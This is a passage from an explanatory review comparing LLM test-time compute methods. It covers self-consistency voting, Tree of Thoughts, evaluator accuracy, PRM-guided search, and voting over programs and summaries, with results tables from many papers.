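### Why strong models gain less from voting

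*Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared a single chain, a vote over five chains and ToT on 11 tasks. The table shows some of its GSM8K results alongside those from 2022. The last column gives the net share of the single chain's errors that the vote removed.

| Model | Chains in the vote | One chain | Vote | Gain in points | Errors removed |
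|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 40 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 40 | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 13% |
| PaLM-540B | 40 | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 22% |

The gain is largest for the models in the middle of the table. A weak model makes many errors, but its most common answer is usually wrong too, so a vote corrects few of them. A strong model makes few errors, so a vote has little to correct. PaLM's single chain was wrong on 43.5% of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B's on 4.5%, so those are the most percentage points that voting or any other method could have added.

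The comparison between the older and newer models is rough, because five chains give a less reliable vote than 40. But more chains could not have raised the maximum possible gain for the newer models.

A small gain in points can still remove a large share of the remaining errors. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. A single chain scored 98%, three chains 99.2% and 15 chains 99.6%. Loo considers a gain of 1.6 points too small to justify using about 15 times as many tokens, and for most uses it probably is. But the error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which would mean two errors instead of ten on 500 questions. Someone who needs very reliable answers might consider that worth the extra tokens.

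Loo also tested the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Going from one chain to 20 raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or one more correct answer out of 250. In 2022, voting raised PaLM's score on HotpotQA from 28.9% to 33.8%, though with a stricter measure that required an exact match.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten chains and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo concludes that extra chains can add noise to problems a model already solves reliably. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it used a second model, rather than a vote count, to choose the most consistent answer from the chains. With more chains, that second model has more text to read and may choose less well. In an ordinary vote, an occasional bad chain would rarely change the result on a question that Flash-Lite nearly always answers correctly.

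### A test in which one model became less accurate

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested four models on 100 GSM8K questions. Mehta sampled both the single chain and the chains used for voting at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
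| Gemini-3-flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |

The fall for Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Only GPT-5.2's gain with five chains is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and one result at that level among eight comparisons is not surprising. No gain for DeepSeek could have been significant, because its single chain missed only two questions, and a vote would have to correct at least six, without making any correct answers wrong, to reach the usual 5% threshold.

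Mehta also found that voting over 20 chains corrected 14 of the 22 answers that Claude Opus 4.5 had gotten wrong with one chain, but made 18 of its 78 correct answers wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The single chain gave the correct answer, $10, but three of the five chains in the vote ended in 12.

Such losses don't necessarily mean that voting harms easy questions, because Mehta classified a question as easy if one sampled chain answered it correctly, which can happen by luck. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question, its first chain may well succeed, but a vote over 20 more chains will probably fail.

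Mehta's explanation is that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" and second-guesses correct answers when it has to produce several chains. That is unlikely, because the model writes each chain without seeing the others. Mehta also found that the share of chains whose answer differed from the one Claude gave without reasoning rose from 27% with one chain per question to 89% with five. Drawing more chains shouldn't change what a typical chain looks like, so something else probably differed between the runs.

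The starting scores are also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78% with one chain, below the 79.8% that Parashar and colleagues measured for the far smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B. Mehta limited each output to 1,024 tokens, and if the parser recognised no final answer, it took the last number in the text. A correct solution that ended with "so she earns $18 on each of the 7 days" could therefore be read as 7. If errors like this vary from chain to chain, voting can remove them, so part of GPT-5.2's gain may come from correcting the parser's mistakes rather than the model's.

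### Tree of Thoughts on newer models

Game of 24 remains the most common test of ToT, and some recent papers still use the original model. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), for example, tests GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles and 20 crosswords as the 2023 experiments, so its results don't show how ToT works with newer models.

Several other papers used different models. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a ToT-style search on Qwen2.5-72B, using almost the same 100 puzzles. *MDToC* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Parashar and colleagues also tested these two models. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

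| Model | One chain | ToT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 1 | Parashar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 59 | Parashar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 69 | Parashar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 35 | Lin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 42 | Parashar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 56 | *MDToC* |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 62 | Parashar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 88 | *MDToC* |

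ToT helped every model except the smallest, so the original gain was not limited to GPT-4. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the implementation. The two results for GPT-4o with ToT differ by 26 points. Parashar and colleagues had the larger models rate states from 1 to 10 instead of using the original three ratings, which may explain part of the difference.

Ordinary depth-first search is a better tool than a language model for solving Game of 24. Lin and colleagues used it to solve all 100 puzzles, examining about 1,600 states on average. The game is still useful for studying how a model searches.

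On other tasks, ToT often did worse than a single chain. Parashar and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 60.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 95.5% to 91.5%. They attribute this to the models misjudging intermediate steps, which led the search to keep wrong ones, and this fits the theory of how pruning errors add up. On StrategyQA, ToT raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 61.5% to 82.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 79.2% to 73.5%.

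Reasoning models can solve many of the same puzzles without an external search. In the tests by Parashar and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of the Game of 24 puzzles in a single pass and the smaller o1-mini solved 77%, about as many as GPT-4 had solved with ToT. o1 did less well on harder puzzles. It solved 60 of 100 in *PEA* (2025), which selected the puzzles ToT solved least often, and 27% of a hard set in *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025). In the Numberland test, its arithmetic was sound, but it often wrongly concluded that no solution existed.

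Those reasoning models are now old. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of another set of Game of 24 puzzles with an average of 1.13 reasoning passes per puzzle, which leaves almost no room for a tree search to improve accuracy on that set. The result comes from a single run, and the method is not quite a plain chain of thought, because it chooses a perspective for the model to reason from.

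ToT can still help a small reasoning model. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested Qwen3-14B on 50 problems from Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. With its reasoning mode off, the model solved 3 problems in a single pass and 7 with a depth-first ToT search. With the mode on, it solved 23 in a single pass and 47 with the search, which used an average of 330,000 tokens per problem.

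Part of that gain may come from the test conditions. Hamm and Ajanovic limited the ToT test to problems solvable in at most eight moves, and they describe no such limit for the single pass. They also adjusted the ToT prompt by hand, adding an example of a move that the model often got wrong. Before these changes, ToT had solved none of the problems. GPT-5 solved every problem in a single pass, so only harder problems could show whether ToT improves on it.

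## Comparisons at equal cost and tests of each component

Self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts (ToT) both use much more computation than a single chain of reasoning, so they should be judged by whether they also beat other methods that use the same amount. Researchers have replaced or removed parts of ToT, one at a time, to see how much each contributes to its gains.

### What Tree of Thoughts costs

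Yao and colleagues published the following costs for GPT-4 on Game of 24. In the first two rows, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 100 outputs is correct.

| Method | Generated tokens | Prompt tokens | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| ToT | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

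ToT generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains and solved many more puzzles. The comparison also favors the chains, because they reach 49% only if a perfect checker picks out the correct answers. A vote over 100 chains solved only 9%. A short program could check the equations in Game of 24, but most tasks have no such program.

The published dollar cost of ToT doesn't match its token counts. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4's August 2023 prices as $0.06 per 1,000 generated tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens. At those prices, the 100 chains cost $0.47, as in the table, but ToT costs $0.37, half the published amount. The number of prompt tokens also looks too low, because the search sends a new prompt, with eight worked examples, for every state it rates.

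When Wang, Jain and colleagues ran ToT themselves, 100 puzzles cost $159.87, or about $1.60 each, which would pay for more than 300 chains per puzzle. The extra chains might close part of the gap to ToT if a checker were used, but they would probably help very little with voting alone, because its accuracy levelled off early.

A narrower search takes less computation. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, ToT's success rate fell from 74% to 45% when it kept one state per round instead of five. Wang, Jain and colleagues got 65% with one state, 77% with three and 74% with five, so in their runs keeping five states instead of three took more computation without improving accuracy.

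On Creative Writing, ToT cost $0.32 per passage and a single chain cost $0.07. Most of the extra cost came from the four passages that the search discarded. Yao and colleagues did not report a vote over five passages written without a shared plan. That test would have cost about the same as ToT and shown how much the planning round adds.

### Seven strategies with the same budget

Wang, Jain and colleagues compared seven reasoning strategies, including self-consistency and ToT. They tested all but ToT on 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA, HotpotQA and TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that require theorems. In the main comparison, each strategy could use at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question.

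Two of the methods compared with self-consistency were multi-agent debate and Reflexion. In debate, six copies of the model answer the question, then read each other's answers and respond again in two further rounds, for a total of 18 queries. In Reflexion, the model criticises its own answer and tries again, up to ten times.

Self-consistency usually matched or beat the more elaborate strategies. The main exception was HotpotQA, where the strategies performed more similarly and a prompt called Plan and Solve did better when combined with voting. That combination is a form of self-consistency, because it takes a vote over chains that begin with a plan.

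The debate shows why extra computation can be less useful in an elaborate method than in a simple one. Its first round consists of six independent answers, the same as self-consistency with six samples. In later rounds, each answer depends on the earlier ones, and the answers become more alike, so a shared mistake is harder to correct. Each query also takes more computation because the prompt now includes the earlier discussion. In self-consistency, a seventh sample is as independent as the first and takes about the same amount of computation.

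When researchers compare methods at equal compute, the result can depend on whether they count queries or tokens. Wang, Jain and colleagues built a strategy that packed four responses into each query. It seemed to beat self-consistency when they counted queries but never when they counted tokens, so they recommend counting tokens.

They tested ToT only on Game of 24, where it clearly beat self-consistency when both used GPT-4. They report that ToT lost by a wide margin with GPT-3.5, but their detailed results support this only if a checker picks the best output. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each method's top-ranked answer was correct, and the percentage for which any of its answers was.

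| Model | Method | Top answer correct | Any answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ToT, five states | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 100 chains | 17 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 | ToT, five states | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 chains | 4 | 46 |

With GPT-3.5, the 100 chains contained a correct answer more often than ToT's final states did, but the top answer was correct for only 4% of the puzzles. The chains are therefore the better choice when a checker can pick out a correct answer, and ToT is better otherwise, though both methods perform poorly with this model.

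### Exchanging the generator and the evaluator

In ToT, the model proposes steps as the generator and judges them as the evaluator. Yao and colleagues used different models for these two roles, and Wang, Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment. The table gives the percentage of Game of 24 puzzles solved.

| Generator | Evaluator | Yao and colleagues | Wang, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
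| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | – | 0 |

Compared with using GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, using a weaker generator lowered the success rate by 43 or 44 points, while using a weaker evaluator lowered it by only 10 or 6. The evaluator is still necessary, since the search solved no puzzles when it chose states at random. GPT-3.5 is apparently good enough at judging whether a few small numbers can make 24. Using it as the evaluator reduced the cost of 100 puzzles from $159.87 to $33.53.

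Repeated ratings contributed less than the choice of model. When GPT-4 rated each state once instead of three times, the top answer was correct for 73% of the puzzles instead of 74%. The share of correct answers among all the final outputs fell more, from 40% to 35%. Rating only once made almost no difference for a user who sees only the top answer, though Wang, Jain and colleagues describe its effect as a significant drop.

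Larger open models show a similar pattern. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters in one of the two jobs, proposing steps or evaluating them, while a simulated component with adjustable accuracy did the other. The simulated evaluator, for example, was given the steps that could lead to a solution and kept a good one with a chosen probability.

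On Game of 24, the largest model's lead as a generator grew as the simulated evaluator improved. When the researchers simulated the generator instead, the three models were almost equally good as evaluators.

Most of the difficulty in Game of 24 comes early. In the first two rounds, fewer than a quarter of the models' proposed steps could still lead to 24. In the third round, even the smallest model's proposals were good more than 78% of the time. Smaller models also often failed at the end, when they had to combine three correct equations into one. They frequently copied an equation from the prompt's examples instead, an error that a better evaluator can't correct.

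Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. With three characters, the puzzle has only eight possible solutions, and ToT often did worse than a single chain. It did better only when the simulated evaluator was very accurate. They suggest that search helps less when there are so few possibilities. Game of 24, by contrast, has 1,536 ways to arrange the numbers and operations by their count.

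### Removing pruning and backtracking

For the crosswords, Yao and colleagues tested the search once without pruning and once without backtracking. They also tested how well it would do if someone with the answer key chose the best state it had found. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Letters | Words | Grids solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
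| Without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Full search, best state chosen with the key | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |

Without backtracking, the search got only 20% of the words right, not much more than the 15.6% of a single chain. But this version could also overwrite letters already in the grid, and it stopped after at most 20 steps, while the full search could take 100. Some of the loss may therefore come from the smaller budget.

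The effect of pruning is more mixed. Without it, the search found the correct grid for four of the 20 puzzles but returned only one of those grids. With pruning, the full search failed to solve three of those four puzzles within its 100 steps. Pruning helped overall but also removed some correct solutions, probably because GPT-4 rejected rare words it didn't recognize.

The last row shows a separate problem with selection. The full search found seven correct grids but returned only four of them, because it chose the state with the most words in place. With a better selection rule, the same search could have solved the other three puzzles.

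### How accurate an evaluator must be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares tree search with re-ranking, a form of best-of-n in which a language model scores complete solutions. The tasks were GSM8K and two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird, answered by writing SQL queries. The generator was always CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming. Re-ranking chose among five samples.

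The researchers first simulated evaluators of different accuracy. Each evaluator started from a score s based on the known answer. It returned s with probability τ and the reversed score, 1 − s, the rest of the time. With τ at 0.9, for example, a correct program (s = 1) would get a score of 0 one time in ten.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the threshold τ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at every threshold up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook re-ranking. A likely reason is that a wrong score affects only one solution in re-ranking but a whole branch in tree search.

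The researchers then measured how often real evaluators gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with program results | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

In the third row, the researchers ran each program, showed the model the result, and gave a score of zero to any program that failed to run. This made the older model much better at judging SQL than GPT-4-Turbo was without the results. Many programming tasks allow partial solutions to be checked by running them, which takes little compute.

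Even with this improved evaluator, tree search did not clearly beat re-ranking. Tree search scored 66.0% on Spider and 22.7% on Bird, while re-ranking scored 67.0% and 22.3%. On GSM8K, tree search scored 51.0% and re-ranking 47.6%, but the researchers ran the search on only 100 of the 500 questions and found no significant difference.

The threshold of 0.9 is therefore not a guarantee. The simulated evaluator made its mistakes at random, so a correct program that scored low once could score high the next time. A real evaluator may score the same wrong program too high every time. In 35 of 61 cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search ended before it found a correct program.

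These comparisons favoured tree search by giving it more computation. With the improved evaluator, tree search took an average of 263 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 18 for re-ranking. In that time, re-ranking could have scored many more than five samples. Chen, White and colleagues left GPT-4-Turbo out of these final tests because of its cost, although it was the only evaluator above 90% on GSM8K. A newer and cheaper model might therefore give a different result.

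This research is compatible with the experiments that found the generator to be more important, because the two covered different ranges of evaluator accuracy. Chen, White and colleagues varied the accuracy of a simulated evaluator over a wide range, while swapping one real model for another changed the evaluator's accuracy much less. A nearly perfect evaluator would help a great deal, as Chen, Wang and colleagues also found in their simulations, but replacing one language model with a larger one may help much less.

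Wang, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely rejected wrong answers when asked to judge whether complete answers were correct. On GSM8K, it accepted 99.2% of the correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it rejected only 2.9% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy on GSM8K was still 93.7% because most of the answers were correct. An evaluator with high overall accuracy can therefore still be poor at finding errors, the skill that pruning requires.

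### Voting against search since 2024

In 2024, several papers studied how best to divide computation between models and methods. Wu and colleagues tested REBASE, and Snell and colleagues compared searches guided by a trained scoring model with models trained to revise their own answers. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) summarises Snell and colleagues' main result, that using little computation on easy questions and more on hard ones can work better than using a larger model. Both the Wu and Snell papers used trained scoring models, which ordinary self-consistency and ToT do not use.

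Later comparisons often favour simple voting. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompting strategies on six models and six benchmarks, with equal numbers of samples and at equal cost. Some elaborate prompts did better with a small budget, but with a large budget, a vote over plain chains of thought had the best average accuracy for every model. This pattern held in about 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks.

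One of their GSM8K questions shows how the order of prompting methods can change. Step-back prompting, in which the model first states the principles that a question involves, gave the correct answer 64% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. Plain chain of thought gave the correct answer 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time.

| Votes | Step-back prompting | Plain chain of thought |
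|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |

The plain prompt overtakes the other because its margin is wider, 40 points to 29. But its advantage over a whole benchmark is small. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited votes, plain chain of thought would beat the next best of five prompts by between 0.1 and 1.0 points, depending on the model. Their results are a good reason to avoid elaborate prompts, but they don't show that the plain prompt is much more accurate.

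These results also provide little evidence about ToT as a search, because the model wrote several complete solutions and chose the most promising, without evaluating partial solutions. This version of ToT was not tested with very large numbers of solutions, partly because the prompt would have become extremely long.

Agarwal and colleagues compared voting with ordinary beam search, which ranks partial outputs by probability. They used eight chains for voting and eight beams for beam search. The table shows AIME 2024 results for five of their models, along with the average number of tokens per question across all their benchmarks.

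| Model | Tokens, beam search | Tokens, vote | Accuracy, beam search | Accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50,300 | 31,600 | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34,800 | 32,000 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 107,000 | 106,000 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98,900 | 89,600 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 33,100 | 35,800 | 33.3% | 83.3% |

They report results for both methods with seven models on four sets of questions. Voting was more accurate in 24 of the 28 comparisons, beam search in two, and two were ties. Some of the differences are only one or two questions, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Wider beams did not help, and for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the width exceeded two.

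This is strong evidence against searching by probability alone, but ToT ranks partial solutions by judging their quality. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) is a fairer test of guided search. It uses a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics with a process reward model (PRM), a verifier trained to score each step of a solution. The table shows average accuracy over 23 mathematics benchmarks.

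| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight chains correct | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search guided by the PRM, four beams | 71.9% |
| Vote over eight chains | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The guided searches generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8 but were no more accurate. Beam search beat the vote by only half a point in this experiment, which is little reason to prefer either for accuracy. Best-of-8 beat the vote by 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant difference.

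The PRM's scores were less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search has to rely on these early scores, while best-of-8 can use the last one. The scores were also less reliable on types of problem absent from the PRM's training data. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model with one PRM, so a better PRM could change the result.

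Guided search can still improve a small model's results. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model using beam search with a PRM was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because it compares a small model using search to a larger model, not search to voting at the same cost.

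The most recent experiments use newer models and measure cost in dollars. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $0.10 per million generated tokens for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-4 cost $60 per million in 2023. The old dollar figures for ToT are therefore out of date, but the relative cost of two methods still matters when both use the same model.

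Selection also remains a problem for the strongest models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, coverage with five attempts was higher than the success rate of a single attempt by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested how much of such a gap a model can close by judging its own solutions. In their method, SCORPIO, the model repeatedly scores its solutions in random groups of four, and the program averages the scores. With 128 solutions per question, accuracy stopped improving an average of 14.3 points below coverage, even though more scoring made the rankings more stable.

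To explain this, they consider pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, where p is the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. They split the error into p² (the squared bias) and p(1 − p) (the variance). Averaging more scores moves p towards 0 or 1, so the variance disappears. But where p moves towards 1, the model picks the wrong solution every time. They estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the error that remains as computation grows. In a preliminary test, using a different model as the judge reduced this bias.

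They also used SCORPIO in a tree search. After every 2,048 tokens, the model scored the partial solutions, and the program dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. They compared this search, at similar total compute, with ThinkPRM, which uses a trained step scorer, and DeepConf, which uses the model's token probabilities. With GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO's best accuracy was about the same as DeepConf's on AIME 2024 and ten points higher than the better of the other two methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across their tests. Repeated ratings had a smaller effect on the top answer in Game of 24.

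The search experiments did not include a plain vote using the same amount of compute. On AIME, where votes are easy to count, such a vote might have done as well as the search. Votes are harder to count on programming problems, so there is a clearer reason to use a search that can evaluate unfinished programs.

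## Experiments that apply voting to other kinds of task

A plurality vote works best when a question has one correct answer, a program can recognise that answer in different chains, and the model gives it more often than any other answer. Many tasks don't meet all three conditions, so researchers have tried other ways to combine samples, such as running programs, averaging ratings or having a model choose among texts.

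### Puzzles with a checkable goal

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 Game of 24 puzzles. For 49 of them, at least one of 100 sampled chains was correct, but voting over 100 chains solved only nine. If both figures come from the same chains, voting produced a wrong answer on 40 puzzles for which at least one chain had a correct equation.

One reason is that correct equations were rare. A single chain was right only 4% of the time, so about 400 of the 10,000 chains were correct. Spread over 49 puzzles, that is about eight correct chains per puzzle, and a wrong equation can easily occur more often than that among the other 92.

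The few correct chains also split their votes, because there are many ways to write a valid equation. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, both (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13) equal 24. The second equation alone has at least 12 forms. The bracket can come before or after the 4, and it can contain 9 + 10 − 13, 10 + 9 − 13, 9 − 13 + 10, 10 − 13 + 9, 9 − (13 − 10) or 10 − (13 − 9). If eight correct chains use eight different forms, a wrong equation that appears twice gets more votes than any of them.

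A program could group equivalent equations before counting, but the vote would be unnecessary because a program that can calculate an equation's value can also check whether it equals 24.

GPT-4 solved more puzzles with a few checked attempts than with a vote over 100 chains. It solved 27% when it wrote an equation directly, received feedback on whether the equation was correct, and revised it up to ten times.

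### Programs

Programs rarely have identical text, so a vote over them usually compares their outputs on the same inputs, as in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) points out that this vote can still favour a wrong program if programs count as the same only when all their outputs match. The method it proposes also gives credit for partial agreement.

Suppose that a function should return the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. Nine sampled programs give these outputs for three lists:

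| Programs | List 3, 7 | Empty list | List −2, −5 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong programs | 7 | −1 | −5 | 12 |
| Two wrong programs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Two wrong programs | 7 | None | −2 | 12 |
| Two correct programs | 7 | 0 | −2 | 14 |

A program's agreement score is the number of the other eight programs that gave the same output on a list, added up over the three lists. A vote that groups programs only if all their outputs match selects one of the three wrong programs in the first row. The agreement score favours the correct programs, because the wrong ones fail on different lists and agree with the correct ones elsewhere. If most programs failed on the same list in the same way, the agreement score could also favour a wrong program.

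Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, tested this kind of rule on LiveCodeBench with 64 programs per problem. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, a single program was correct 30.8% of the time and the selected program 41.2%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so the rule achieved more than half of the possible gain. The benchmark supplied the test inputs but not the correct outputs, and accuracy could be lower if a model wrote the inputs.

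Launer and colleagues also trained the model to match its own consensus. This raised the accuracy of a single program to as much as 36.9%, but coverage fell by two to five points. They think the training reinforced errors, because the model's programs often agreed on wrong outputs.

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared several voting rules on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The experiments used three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort, with 50 programs and 50 model-written test inputs per problem. One rule discarded every program that raised an error on any input, then chose the largest group with identical outputs. It scored between 39% and 77%. Three rules that kept programs with errors and compared their behaviour scored between 91% and 99%.

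Most of this gap comes from the filter. A model-written input may be outside the range the problem allows, which can make a correct program raise an error. Returning the first program with valid syntax scored between 91% and 97%. The three better rules ranged from 2.4 points above this baseline to 2.4 points below it, so voting added little on these fairly easy problems.

The choice of test inputs mattered more than the choice among the three better rules. With Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval+, accuracy was about 86% when the only inputs were the examples in the problem description. It rose to about 97% when the model first listed different kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote several of each. With the same inputs, the three rules differed by at most 1.4 points.

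Some errors remained because the correct program was in the minority. The rule that Jiang and colleagues studied most closely made 119 such errors across the 18 combinations of model, effort and benchmark. In 88 of those cases, a single greedy program was correct.

A test that includes the expected output is more useful than agreement among programs, because one correct program can then be chosen over any number of wrong ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a small model write several programs in parallel, chose one that passed the available tests, and measured its accuracy with separate tests. The table compares two sizes of the same Qwen coding model.

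| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model needed less than a quarter of the memory and was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on Nvidia hardware. The larger model had only one attempt, so this comparison doesn't show that size stops mattering once tests are available. A 14B model with eight attempts was more accurate than the 7B model on all four benchmarks, though only by 0.1 points on HumanEval+.

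When no tests exist, the model has to write its own. Galanti and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of the 7B model and 50 attempts per problem. On BigCodeBench, accuracy was 67.9% with the benchmark's tests and 53.5% with the model's own, compared with 46.3% for a single attempt.

Failures had three causes: the model wrote no correct program, its tests gave the same results for correct and wrong programs, or the selection rule picked a wrong program even though the test results differed. With 500 attempts per problem, tests that couldn't separate the programs lowered the score by 5.4 to 18.6 points, depending on the benchmark, and bad choices by the selection rule lowered it by 4.3 to 7.7. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the problems had no correct program among the 500, so better tests could not have helped on those problems.

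### Free text

Summaries and open-ended answers have no short final answer to count. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, handled this by putting all the samples in one prompt and having the model choose the most consistent one. The prompt resembles a vote prompt in Tree of Thoughts, except that the model judges how well the samples agree rather than how promising each one is. In one example, the answers were lists of names, no two lists matched, and the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

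The table shows their results with eight samples. In BIRD-SQL, the ordinary vote groups database queries by the results they return. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that a trained GPT-3 model classifies as truthful. The GovReport score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by an expert.

| Task | Model | Greedy | Ordinary vote | Universal Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
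| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| BIRD-SQL | GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | – | 67.7 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.8 | – | 82.5 |
| GovReport | PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | – | 40.2 |

The method was about as accurate as voting on tasks where voting was possible, and it improved on greedy decoding on the other tasks. However, accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and with counting, neither of which is a problem for a program that counts extracted answers.

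Agreement was also not the best criterion for summaries. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose the most detailed summary instead, the GovReport score rose from 40.2 to 42.4. This score only measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so readers might not prefer the more detailed ones.

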